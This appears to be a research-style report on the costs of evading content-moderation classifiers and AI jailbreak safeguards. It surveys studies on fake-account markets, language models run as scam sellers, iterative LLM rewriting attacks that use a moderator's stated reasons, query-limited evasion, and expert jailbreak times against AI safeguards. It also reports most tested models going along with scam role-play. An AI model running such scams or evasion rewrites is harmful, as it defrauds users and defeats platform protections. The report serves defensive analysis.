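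*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), written for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, gives late-2025 prices for ready-made accounts: about nine euro cents on Facebook, seven on TikTok and less than one on Instagram. The Instagram price is far below the Cambridge average for a single code, perhaps because sellers register accounts with the cheapest numbers, or because the accounts don't last. The researchers also bought roughly 99,000 fake likes, comments, shares and views on seven platforms for €252, or about four for a cent. Five weeks later the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts involved, up from 13% the year before. The researchers conclude that manipulation is still cheap, but that the same effect now costs more.

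Removing a fake account didn't always remove the engagement it had produced. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted 96% of the fake accounts, but about 70% of the fake engagement remained after four weeks, so the customer kept most of what it had paid for.

### What generative AI changes

AI has made the labour almost free for scams that need a conversation. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten commercial language models play a seller who offers free garden furniture but asks for a delivery fee of $70, or $35 as a first instalment. The same models played the buyers. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended in a simulated payment, and running both sides of all the conversations cost about 2.5 cents per payment. A scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent per payment with four of the models.

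The buyers in the experiment were software instructed to want the furniture, which made them much easier to persuade than people, so the 61% success rate means little outside the experiment. The cost is more informative, because even if real people were a hundred times harder to persuade, a scammer using the cheapest models would spend about 50 cents for each payment of at least $35. One model refused every conversation, but eight of the ten went along almost every time, so a scammer can choose one of those.

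In the profit formula, this mostly raises *v*, the amount earned from each post that gets past the filter. A scammer talks only to people who answer a post, so the cost of those conversations reduces *v*. With that cost almost gone, posts that attract few replies, or replies from doubtful people, may become worth sending. Squire notes that a working scam still needs a listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money.

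A simulation in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) suggests that the supply of mule accounts, which are bank accounts for passing on stolen money, can become the bottleneck. The simulated scammer starts with 50 of these accounts and faces software that poses as victims to draw information out of scammers. Making the scammer's messages up to eight times cheaper, or letting the scammer contact up to eight times as many people a day, changed the pace of the campaign but didn't remove the limit set by the mule accounts. The scammer reached more real victims before the accounts ran out only when the decoy victims were spread more thinly. The result assumes that mule accounts are scarce, but it shows why cheap text need not lead to unlimited fraud.

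For single messages, AI's effect on *c* depends on what the AI replaces. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that generating a fraudulent email tailored to one person's social media posts costs $0.002 to $0.004. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of a human writer, since freelancers in the 2015 survey charged spammers $2 to $4 for an English article. But it is 25 to 50 times what Storm's customers would have paid to send a standard email, and more than a passing post earns in the invented example. Personalized messages pay only if they raise the response enough, which is easy to imagine for bank fraud and harder for cheap pills.

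AI also removes much of the manual work around each post. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that wrote posts, made pictures and videos, and published them from fake accounts without human help. They found €10 would pay for thousands of images or hundreds of videos. They could also automate account registration on TikTok, YouTube, X and Instagram, but Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended their automated accounts.

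Varied wording may extend *N*, since a platform can't block a whole campaign by matching one text. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam text messages that people posted on Reddit, finds that over 95% of them resemble others in meaning but not in sentence structure. Scams that ask for a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became widely available, but the timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused the rise. Storm's software was already making every email slightly different in 2008, but it used templates and word lists, whereas a language model can rewrite the whole message.

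The evidence on *F* is thinner. AI can do much of the work of inventing disguises, but an attacker who tests them on the live platform still loses an account each time a test is caught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that finding a method takes 10,000 test posts and the platform catches 90% of them. At ten cents an account, the 9,000 lost accounts cost $900. If labour made up the other $1,100 of the original $2,000 and AI did all of it for free, *F* would fall to $900 and the break-even volume would fall from 5.1 million posts to about 2.3 million. If the platform blocked the method after 1 million posts, the attacker would still lose about $500. The saving would be larger for an attacker who could test disguises privately on a similar classifier, because they would risk no accounts until the disguise was ready.

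In all these cases, the costs that AI hardly reduces, especially those of accounts and ways to receive money, make up a larger share of the attacker's remaining costs. A platform that makes accounts expensive to replace has therefore lost much less protection than one that relied on spam being tedious to write, because AI has removed that tedium.

### Attackers who do not need a profit

A government that wants to influence an election doesn't need its posts to earn anything, and neither does a political movement or an angry former partner. For them *v* has no price in dollars, so no level of cost makes the bracket negative in any useful sense. But a campaign still has a budget. If it can spend *B* dollars, the number of posts it gets through is

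(1 − *d*)(*B* − *F*) / (*c* + *da*).

The table shows what $100,000 would buy at the costs in the invented example.

| Conditions | Posts that get through |
|---|---|
| *d* = 0.005, accounts at $0.10 | 163 million |
| Same, accounts at $0.20 | 89 million |
| Same as the first row, but the platform blocks each method after 1 million posts | 38 million |
| *d* = 0.9, accounts at $0.10 | 109,000 |

In the third row, the campaign must pay the $2,000 again for each new method. Doubling the account price ended the spammer's business, but it cuts this campaign's volume by only a little under half. The catch rate matters far more. At 90%, the campaign still gets posts through, but only about 1/1,500 as many.

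The market prices may not apply to the best-funded attackers. Dek, the Cambridge study's co-lead author, says that state actors often use their own infrastructure, though he suspects that they outsource some of the work to smaller sellers. Commercial sellers' accounts do carry political material. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement only for harmless posts, then looked at what else the same accounts were promoting. Most of it was commercial, much of it cryptocurrency scams, but they also found praise for China's armed forces on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok. One apparently Russian seller took in about $265,000 over 26 months, and its business declined after the 2024 election year, which is consistent with political demand but doesn't prove it. Since $265,000 is a very small sum for a government, price rises of the size Google achieved would probably not stop a state determined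 to buy.

Cutting volume helps most when a campaign depends on volume. In the same NATO centre's report, the detection company Cyabra describes newer fake accounts that post a few AI-written comments under journalists' and influencers' posts, where many people will read them. Cyabra argues that a few such comments can do more than a large network of fake accounts talking to each other. This kind of campaign may need only a few hundred accounts, which would still cost only a few hundred dollars at WhatsApp prices.

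The formula mostly measures the wrong things for the former partner, who spends evenings rather than money on the attack. Losing an account can still matter if it is the sender's own and has years of photographs and friends attached to it. After that, a new account costs about ten cents, or nothing for someone with a spare phone number.

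## How robust must a classifier be to be useful?

How robust a classifier needs to be depends on whom the platform wants to stop and how much harm each successful evasion does. A spammer stops when posting costs more than it earns, but a government or an angry former partner may carry on almost regardless of the money or effort it takes.

It is unrealistic to require a classifier that no input can fool, because every classifier misses some posts that nobody disguised, and an attacker only has to find one of those and copy it. Blocking everything is the only sure way to prevent such misses. Human reviewers wouldn't meet the standard either, since camouflage and disguises fool people too, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. Developers of AI models have reached a similar view of the classifiers that guard their own systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about one of the company's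 Claude models, describes full robustness as probably impossible and gives the goal as making a successful bypass costly and laborious.

### Classification as a game with costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter's owner gains one point for each correct decision and loses one for each spam message that gets through. Blocking a legitimate message loses the owner 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the version of the game, because missing a real message can be disastrous, while seeing an advertisement is only a nuisance. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each message that gets through and loses some for each change made to it. The spammer therefore looks for the changes that will get a message through with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain.

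The researchers tried this on 2,412 honest messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost one for each word changed, which allowed up to 20 changes. The table gives the results with a 10-point penalty for blocking an honest message.

| Filter and spam | Spam missed (of 481) | Honest messages blocked (of 2,412) |
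|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, spam with added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter designed for added words, same spam | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, spam with synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter designed for synonyms, same spam | 164 | 1 |

The third row shows a very large recovery, but the spammer had no chance to respond to the new filter. Dalvi and colleagues built it with full knowledge of the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer was still attacking the old one. When they let both sides keep adapting in the added-words game, the two never reached stable strategies. Words that helped spam get through in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and then they became useful again. The redesigned filter still did better than an ordinary one in every round.

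In practice, neither the platform nor the spammer knows the other's costs this precisely. But the spammer's rule still applies, so a platform needs to know the cost of the cheapest alteration that evades its classifier.

### The cheapest message that passes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this the minimal adversarial cost. Let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier *c* flags a message *x* and 0 if it passes it. Let *a*(*x*) be what the attacker loses by sending *x* instead of the message they would ideally send. Then

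MAC(*c*, *a*) = min *a*(*x*) over all *x* with *c*(*x*) = 0.

The loss can be money or a weaker sales pitch. Removing a product's name from an advertisement, for instance, would usually weaken the pitch more than removing any other word. In the simplest version, each change has its own loss, and the losses add up.

A filter that scores only five words is small enough to work through by hand. It adds up the points for the words in a message and blocks any message that totals more than 4. The numbers are invented.

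| Word | Points | Change open to the spammer | Drop in score | Cost to the spammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | +4 | remove it | 4 | 10 |
| free | +3 | remove it | 3 | 3 |
| click | +2 | remove it | 2 | 4 |
| meeting | −3 | add it | 3 | 1 |
| thanks | −1 | add it | 1 | 1 |

The spammer's ideal message contains "pills", "free" and "click". It scores 9, so the spammer has to lower the score by at least 5. No single change is enough. Adding both harmless words costs little but lowers the score by only 4. Removing "free" and adding "meeting" lowers it by 6 at a cost of 4, and every other combination that works costs at least 5. The minimal adversarial cost is therefore 4. A spammer who gains 6 from each passing message will make the change, but one who gains 3 won't.

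Now suppose the filter's owner stops giving credit for "meeting", since anyone can add it. The cheapest way to get past the filter is then to remove both "free" and "click", which costs 7, so the spammer who gains 6 gives up too. But the filter now also blocks an honest message that asks colleagues to click on a link to book a free meeting room, because its score rises from 2 to 5.

The minimum is calculated for a spammer who knows the points. Lowd and Meek mainly asked how close a spammer could get to it without knowing them, by sending test messages and seeing which ones the filter blocked. Their procedure starts from an honest message that passes and turns it back into spam one change at a time, keeping only the changes that still pass. If all changes cost the same, five tests can be enough to find the minimum for the toy filter. For any filter that adds up points in this way, they proved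 that the number of tests grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, and that the result costs at most twice the minimum. Working out whether a particular word matters at all can be computationally intractable, but an attacker can find a low-cost evasion without learning how the filter works.

Lowd and Meek tested the procedure on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by recipients as spam or legitimate. The median disguise required changing between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and on the list of words the simulated spammer could try. More than half of the disguises changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and none changed more than 50% extra. These results exclude the runs in which the search never got started, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other, though Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually avoid this problem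 by starting from different messages.

The median number of tests ranged from 9,000 to 261,000. That offers little protection when tests are nearly free, as they are for a spammer who emails their own mailbox. But if every second test lost an account worth ten cents, 9,000 tests would cost $450 and 261,000 would cost about $13,000, as part of the fixed cost of finding a method. Lowd and Meek didn't design their procedure to keep the number of tests low, so a spammer who knows the field would need fewer.

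They also describe a classifier that is very hard to attack. It passes exactly two messages, and an attacker who knows one can find the other only by a lucky guess or an enormous search. But it would also block practically all honest mail, so a classifier that is hard to evade is of little use unless its false positives are also limited.

### What does the attacker have to keep?

Few real attackers are limited by how many words they can change, although counting changed words is convenient for theory. Gilmer and colleagues instead group attackers by what they are free to submit.

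| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given item with changes that nobody can notice | They found no convincing one |
| A given item with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A banned person in disguise, passing both guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Anything that carries the payload | Spam, malware, or offensive pictures posted by a troll |
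| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

Most people who evade moderation have to preserve either a particular item or just a payload. Someone who posts an intimate picture to humiliate a former partner needs that person to be recognisable, but a spammer can write a new advertisement from scratch.

By 2018, well over fifty papers on defending classifiers had tested them against changes that were close to unnoticeable. In the usual test, the attacker can change the pixels of a randomly chosen image by a small total amount. Many of these papers gave security as their reason, but Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible and found none. People watching a pirated boxing match, for example, will accept odd cropping or a thick border because they want to see the fight.

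The pixel measure is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks but usually counts as a large alteration, while two pictures at the same measured distance from an original can look completely different from each other. Attackers also usually prefer the easiest method. Knocking over a stop sign takes less effort and expertise than altering it so that image classifiers misread it, as researchers had done.

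A moderation classifier that can be fooled by an invisible change certainly has a serious problem, because such a change also preserves the payload. Resisting invisible changes is very weak evidence of robustness, since real attackers can make much bigger ones. If the platform accepted more errors on ordinary posts to gain that resistance, it may have made its classifier worse. Invisibility may help attackers deny what they did or use a method for longer before anyone notices it, but if an invisible change doesn't work, they can try a visible one.

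### A target for bulk scam posts

A platform can combine these ideas into a robustness target, which is a limit on how much a given attacker with a given budget can get past the classifier. The example below is for bulk scam posts and uses invented figures.

| Part of the target | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An organised scammer who uses commercial language models and can see which posts disappear, but not the classifier's scores |
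| Budget | $10,000, four weeks and up to 50,000 test posts, with each lost account costing ten cents out of the $10,000 |
| Payload | A working link to the scam and an offer that an ordinary reader understands |
| Share allowed through | At most half of the altered posts over the four weeks |
| False positives | At most 1 in 10,000 permitted posts |
| Time to block a new method | 24 hours or 20,000 posts, whichever comes first |

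A classifier that lets half of all scam posts through can still make scamming unprofitable. If each passing post brings in five cents, the break-even formula shows that the scammer loses money once the platform catches about a third of posts. At the sending cost used earlier, a hundredth of a cent per post, and a catch rate of one half, $10,000 pays for about 200,000 posts. The 100,000 that pass bring in $5,000, so the scammer loses half the budget. If the platform finds 100,000 scam posts intolerable, it could let only a tenth of posts through, and the same budget would then get about 11,000 past the classifier.

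A time limit alone would be too weak. If the platform didn't limit the posting rate, a scammer with a method that always passes could send a million posts in a day for $100 and take in $50,000. If the platform stopped the method after 20,000 posts, the scammer would take in only $1,000, and would profit only if finding the method had used up fewer than about 10,000 accounts. The easier of Lowd and Meek's two filters would fail this requirement, because 9,000 tests with half of them caught would use up only 4,500 accounts.

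Meta says its wrongful removals of all kinds came to less than 0.1% of content in one quarter. A scam classifier is only one of many classifiers on a platform, so the target limits its false positive rate to a tenth of that, or 0.01%. At that rate, it could still wrongly flag 10,000 posts a day on a platform with a hundred million permitted posts a day.

To find out whether its classifier meets the target, the platform has to pay people to play the scammer and let them respond to what the classifier blocks. Testing on a fixed set of old scam posts isn't enough. Gilmer and colleagues cite work in which other researchers attacked 18 published defences and found them weaker than reported. If a defence seems to hold up better against a stronger attacker than a weaker one, the testers didn't attack hard enough, because the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one.

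### When one success is enough

A platform can tolerate some scam posts because each does little damage on average, and the total harm grows with the number that get through. With other kinds of post, the first one that gets through does almost all the harm. If someone publishes the address of a woman hiding from a violent husband, having blocked earlier attempts does little to protect her.

Catch rates are misleading for harms that take only one successful attempt. If a classifier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and a person who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and a person who learns from each failure should do better than these figures suggest. The defender therefore needs to know how much work the first success takes.

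AI developers have this problem with dangerous knowledge. They use classifiers to check users' requests and the model's responses, so that the model won't help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for most or all of the harmful requests in a field. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the refusal rate doesn't show how long a skilled person would need to find a jailbreak that works reliably.

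The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures that time directly by having its experts attack AI systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. On requests related to biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for the first system, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so the second system was harder to jailbreak but not immune.

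The time needed to break a safeguard also depends heavily on what the developer chose to protect. According to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), AISI's testers needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers had done on defence. The Decoder reports that in 2026 AISI's testers needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

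### How much is an expert hour worth?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from a developer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak but refused too many harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a later system that refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Outside testers, who could earn bounties, tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions that were each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious weakness and no attack that got answers to all eight questions.

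The person who found the serious weakness spent 30 hours on it, while the 1,736 hours include the time of everyone who failed. An attacker who starts today can't know whether they will succeed, so the larger figure is a better guide to how long an average tester would need, and the smaller one to how long a talented or lucky person might.

Finding only one weakness in 198,000 attempts also doesn't prove that the newer system is more robust than an older Anthropic system, on which testers had found 13 in 695,000. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The newer system is probably still better. Bounty hunters also aren't the strongest attackers. They had found no attack that got all eight questions answered on an intermediate version either, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks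 for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Attacks may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks of the kind that got past the older system. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. This is a cost in Lowd and Meek's sense, because what the attacker gets past the classifier is worth less than what they wanted. The large gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

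Expert time is hard to price, but at an assumed rate of $200 an hour, seven hours would cost $1,400, which would not stop a serious criminal group. The scarcity of people with the skill is a bigger obstacle, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Official testers can also have help that outsiders lack. For example, Anthropic gave British and American government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which showed how close each attempt had come. An equally skilled outsider would probably need more time.

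However, in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool uses computing time and queries instead of hours of human work, so a target stated only in human hours soon goes out of date. The target also needs a limit on queries, as the scam target does.

A jailbreak that is hard to find can also be shared with people who did none of the work. After that, protection depends on how fast the developer learns of it and blocks it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it paid bounties for universal jailbreaks and hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for them.

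Fixing a classifier after someone finds a way around it can take weeks. Amazon researchers found a way past the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government restricted access to it. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. By 30 June, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Nobody could use the method on the public model in the meantime, but a social network with billions of users can hardly go offline while it fixes a classifier.

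People also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic found that eight other models, several of them much weaker, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic had already disputed a separate claim, made soon after the launch, that someone had jailbroken the model. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, regardless of the other three factors.

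Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score 0 today. A safeguard may therefore only have to work until defenders have other defences in place. AISI calls the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and malicious people being able to use it in practice an "adaptation buffer". A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to evade won't provide much of a buffer if the expert publishes the result. For some harms, such as help with a biological weapon, defenders may need years to prepare.

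## How do current classifiers hold up in tests?

In published tests, the share of altered items that get past the classifier ranges from under 1% to nearly 100%. Part of that range reflects differences between classifiers, but much of it comes from how the researchers set up the attack. Some researchers alter every item once, in a way they chose beforehand, as Kurita and colleagues did in 2019. Others let the attacker see which attempts failed and try again, which is closer to what an adaptive attacker does on a real platform.

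### Alterations chosen in advance

A platform without its own classifiers can send its users' pictures to a commercial screening service. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested three such services with about 600,000 queries. To compare them, they took 1,000 pornographic images and applied simple alterations that required no knowledge of how the services work. Each service had flagged over 90% of the original images, and they measured how many of those flagged images passed after being altered.

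| Flagged images that passed after alteration | Amazon Rekognition | Google Cloud SafeSearch | OpenAI omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed alteration A | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Fixed alteration B | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Fixed alteration C | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| An adjustable alteration, at one similarity limit | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

Alteration A worked seven times as often against Amazon's service as against Google's, so a platform can't judge one service by another's results. An attacker who tried all three fixed alterations on every image would succeed a little more often than with the best one alone. Between 6.3% and 8.2% of the images would get past Google's service, and between 44% and 49% past Amazon's, depending on how often the alterations succeed on the same images.

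For the adjustable alteration, the researchers used the highest strength that kept a computed similarity score at 0.6 or above, where 1 means identical. They didn't ask people whether the pictures were still worth looking at.

The low single-digit percentages also apply only to pornography. Alecci and colleagues tried the same fixed alterations on other material, using only OpenAI's service. After alteration, 14% to 21% of the flagged hateful memes passed, as did 16% to 35% of the flagged images in a set covering sex, violence and self-harm. Within that set, self-harm images passed most often, averaged over all the alterations.

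A test with no retries can produce very high miss rates if the researchers pick items that software finds hard. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Making MLLMs Blind*, assembled 1,700 images containing harmful wording, about two-thirds of them from the web and the rest generated. They kept an image only if at least two of three people could read the words. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, classified 98.6% of the images as safe, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 84.5% as safe. Usually the models had failed to read the text. GPT-5 transcribed it correctly in only 21.6% of the images. These percentages are of all the images, not just those the models had first caught in a plainer form. The results show that people can read a good deal of text that these models can't, but they don't show how the models would do on a typical evasive image.

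### A classifier that misses most things anyway

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the tool that the live-streaming site Twitch gives streamers to filter their chat. They opened streams that nobody else could see and sent in over 107,000 comments from four research collections of hateful and harmless text.

At its strictest setting, Twitch's AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments. On two collections in which the hatred is mostly implied, it caught 6% or 7%. When the same researchers gave several openly available language models only Twitch's guidelines as instructions, the models caught between 72% and 86%. AutoMod seems to depend heavily on slurs, because when the researchers added slurs to 110 hateful comments that it had let through, it blocked all of them. It also blocked 98.5% of a set of harmless statements that used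 sensitive words to educate or encourage people, and 89.5% at a more moderate setting.

Shukla and colleagues then altered 50 sensitive phrases in six ways. AutoMod had caught all 50 in their original form, but it caught only 4% after some of the alterations. It did much better at catching altered versions of a few of the most notorious slurs. The 4% is a rough figure because the test was small, allowed no retries, and used hand-picked phrases. Much of the hatred on Twitch needs no alteration to get through, since AutoMod usually misses hateful messages that contain no slurs.

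AutoMod was also predictable. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones or changed the order. A message that has passed once should therefore keep passing until Twitch changes the filter.

### Twelve rounds of rewriting

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses an attacker that learns from its failed attempts. The benchmark starts from 5,002 real posts that escaped moderation until users reported them. The posts came from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms, and covered advertising that lures people elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

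The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar aims and wording. For each group, a language model rewrote all the posts by one shared method, and the moderation model under test passed or blocked each rewrite and gave its reasons. The attacking model had twelve rounds to improve the method. In each round, it used those reasons to propose a new one, which it kept only if the results improved. Searching for one method per group imitates a bulk operator well, because a bulk operator needs a method that can be reused across many posts.

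A rewrite succeeded only if it passed and kept its payload, meaning here that its harmful intent was still recognisable. A language model compared each rewrite with the original and graded it from 1 to 5, and a 3 was enough. For an advertisement with contact details, a 3 means the details are mostly complete but take a lot of reasoning to recover. A determined buyer of something illegal might make that effort, but most people scrolling past the advertisement would not.

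Human checkers found the model's grading too strict overall. They reviewed 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. The model had counted 272 of these as recognisable, and the checkers agreed on 228. But they also saw harmful intent in 128 of the 166 it had rejected. Jian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as a lower bound. That is fair for measuring whether the meaning survives, but less so if the post also has to attract a customer.

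| Moderation model | Original posts missed | Successes after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The middle column shows the result of an ordinary fixed test. Many of the original posts already contained disguises added by their writers, so a researcher who stopped after this test would have put recall under attack at about 62%. After twelve rounds, recall was at most 20%. The attack success rate among the posts first caught was at least 68%.

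Most of the increase came in the early rounds, so a patient attacker has only a modest advantage over one who gives up after a few tries. The fixed test was misleading for some groups of posts. In one group, which tried to draw readers to social media accounts, the seven models caught every original post, but 94.2% of the rewrites evaded detection.

Jian and colleagues told the models to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient. This instruction probably raised the figures in both columns, but it can't explain the whole difference between them because it was the same each time. They didn't test a stricter instruction, which might have stopped more rewrites but also more innocent posts.

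On average, rewrites got past the models least often for abuse (62.5%) and most often for pornography (91.7%). GPT-5.5 was weakest on gambling and fraud, where 97.7% of rewrites succeeded, compared with 46.8% for abuse. If that held on a real platform, the model would do worst against people with a financial reason to keep trying.

The researchers used only Chinese posts, partly because evasive rewriting is especially rich and easy to observe on Chinese platforms. They expect the same weakness in other languages, but the 80.3% figure is not an estimate for English. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

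### Safety training and the attacker's own tools

Jian and colleagues also tested three much smaller open models, each with and without extra safety training on 5,000 labelled posts from a real moderation platform. The attack's average success rate against these six versions was 91.2%. The training lowered the rate from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model, but the rate rose slightly for the other two, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%. On average, training lowered the success rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The training posts were ordinary moderation examples rather than rewrites from the attack, so training on those rewrites might help more, as it did for Kurita and colleagues.

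The choice of attacking model mattered far more. The main test used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the researchers picked because it was less likely to refuse. They then tried two other attackers against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| What Gemini 3.1 Pro received | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original posts, no rewriting | 37.1% |
| Rewrites by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Rewrites by Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| Rewrites by GPT-5.5 | 12.29% |

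Qwen3-32B barely improved on sending the posts unchanged, and an attacker who relied on GPT-5.5 would have done much better without it. For 79.49% of the requests, GPT-5.5 refused, gave a warning or wrote something that broke no rules. When it cooperated, about 60% of its rewrites succeeded, though these may have been the milder posts. Its overall success rate of 12.29% therefore mostly reflects its refusals and is weak evidence of how robust Gemini is. That rate is realistic only for an attacker who can't get a more compliant model, and DeepSeek's was available.

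### How many attempts does the attacker get?

Twelve rounds on a group of posts is a moderate number of attempts, and research on misinformation classifiers has often allowed far more. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) introduced BODEGA, a set of tests that runs attacks against classifiers for propaganda, false claims, rumours and heavily partisan news. BODEGA sets no limit on the attacker's queries but records how many are sent. Good attacks needed from under 60 to just over 100 queries per item for short texts, and several hundred to several thousand for long texts.

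People who post a thousand versions of the same article will usually lose their account before one gets past the classifier. A follow-up paper, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), therefore capped the attacker at 50 queries per item, based on estimates that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. It also introduced TREPAT, an attack that uses a language model to suggest rewordings. The table compares a strong older method with the simpler, more aggressive of TREPAT's two versions.

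| Text | Average length | Older method, no cap (queries used) | Older method, 50 queries | TREPAT, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked for propaganda | 24 words | 72% (76) | 35% | 56% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 words | 83% (153) | 31% | 64% |
| Twitter threads checked for rumours | 320 words | 62% (860) | 5% | 17% |
| News articles checked for partisanship | 709 words | 90% (910) | 0% | 30% |

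The percentages are shares of items on which the classifier changed its verdict. The uncapped figures average over four classifiers and the capped ones are for BERT alone, so small differences between them mean nothing. But on news articles the older method went from succeeding nine times in ten to never succeeding, because it used up its 50 queries before it could change a verdict. With a cap of 250, some methods designed for unlimited queries overtook TREPAT. So the number of queries researchers allow affects which attack looks most dangerous.

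These percentages count changes in either direction, including credible texts that the classifier began to flag, which doesn't help anyone evade it. Some of the altered texts had also lost their original meaning. On the propaganda sentences, the aggressive version of TREPAT changed more verdicts than the older method, but its rewrites were less faithful to the originals (average similarity 0.54, compared with 0.72). In the BODEGA study, researchers read 80 of the best-scoring alterations by one method and found that 14 had changed the meaning too much to be useful.

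Larger classifiers weren't reliably harder to fool. On fact-checking, BODEGA's best attack scored 27% higher against a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma than against the much smaller BERT. Li and colleagues found that the largest of four Qwen models let through 90.4% of their test images and the smallest 91.9%. In Jian and colleagues' test, the leading models did better than the small ones but still failed most of the time.

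### What do the tests assume about the attacker?

| Test | Feedback | Limit on attempts | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alecci and colleagues, fixed alterations | None used | One per alteration | None |
| Li and colleagues | None used | One | None |
| Shukla and colleagues, altered phrases | None used | One per alteration | Repeated bans during the audit |
| Jian and colleagues | Verdict and written reasons | Twelve rounds per group | None |
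| Przybyła and colleagues, BODEGA | Numerical score | None | None |
| Przybyła and colleagues, TREPAT | Numerical score | 50 per item | None |

The tests favor the attacker most by providing detailed feedback, such as the classifier's score or written reasons for its decision. A score shows the attacker that a change helped even when the post is still blocked, and written reasons may reveal what to change next. An ordinary user learns at most that a post was rejected, and may not learn even that if the platform quietly shows the post to fewer people. Przybyła and colleagues kept TREPAT reliant on a numerical score partly so that nobody could use it directly against a real platform. BODEGA also gives the attacker the classifier's training data. Such tests probably overstate how often someone who sees only rejections would succeed, though nobody has measured by how much.

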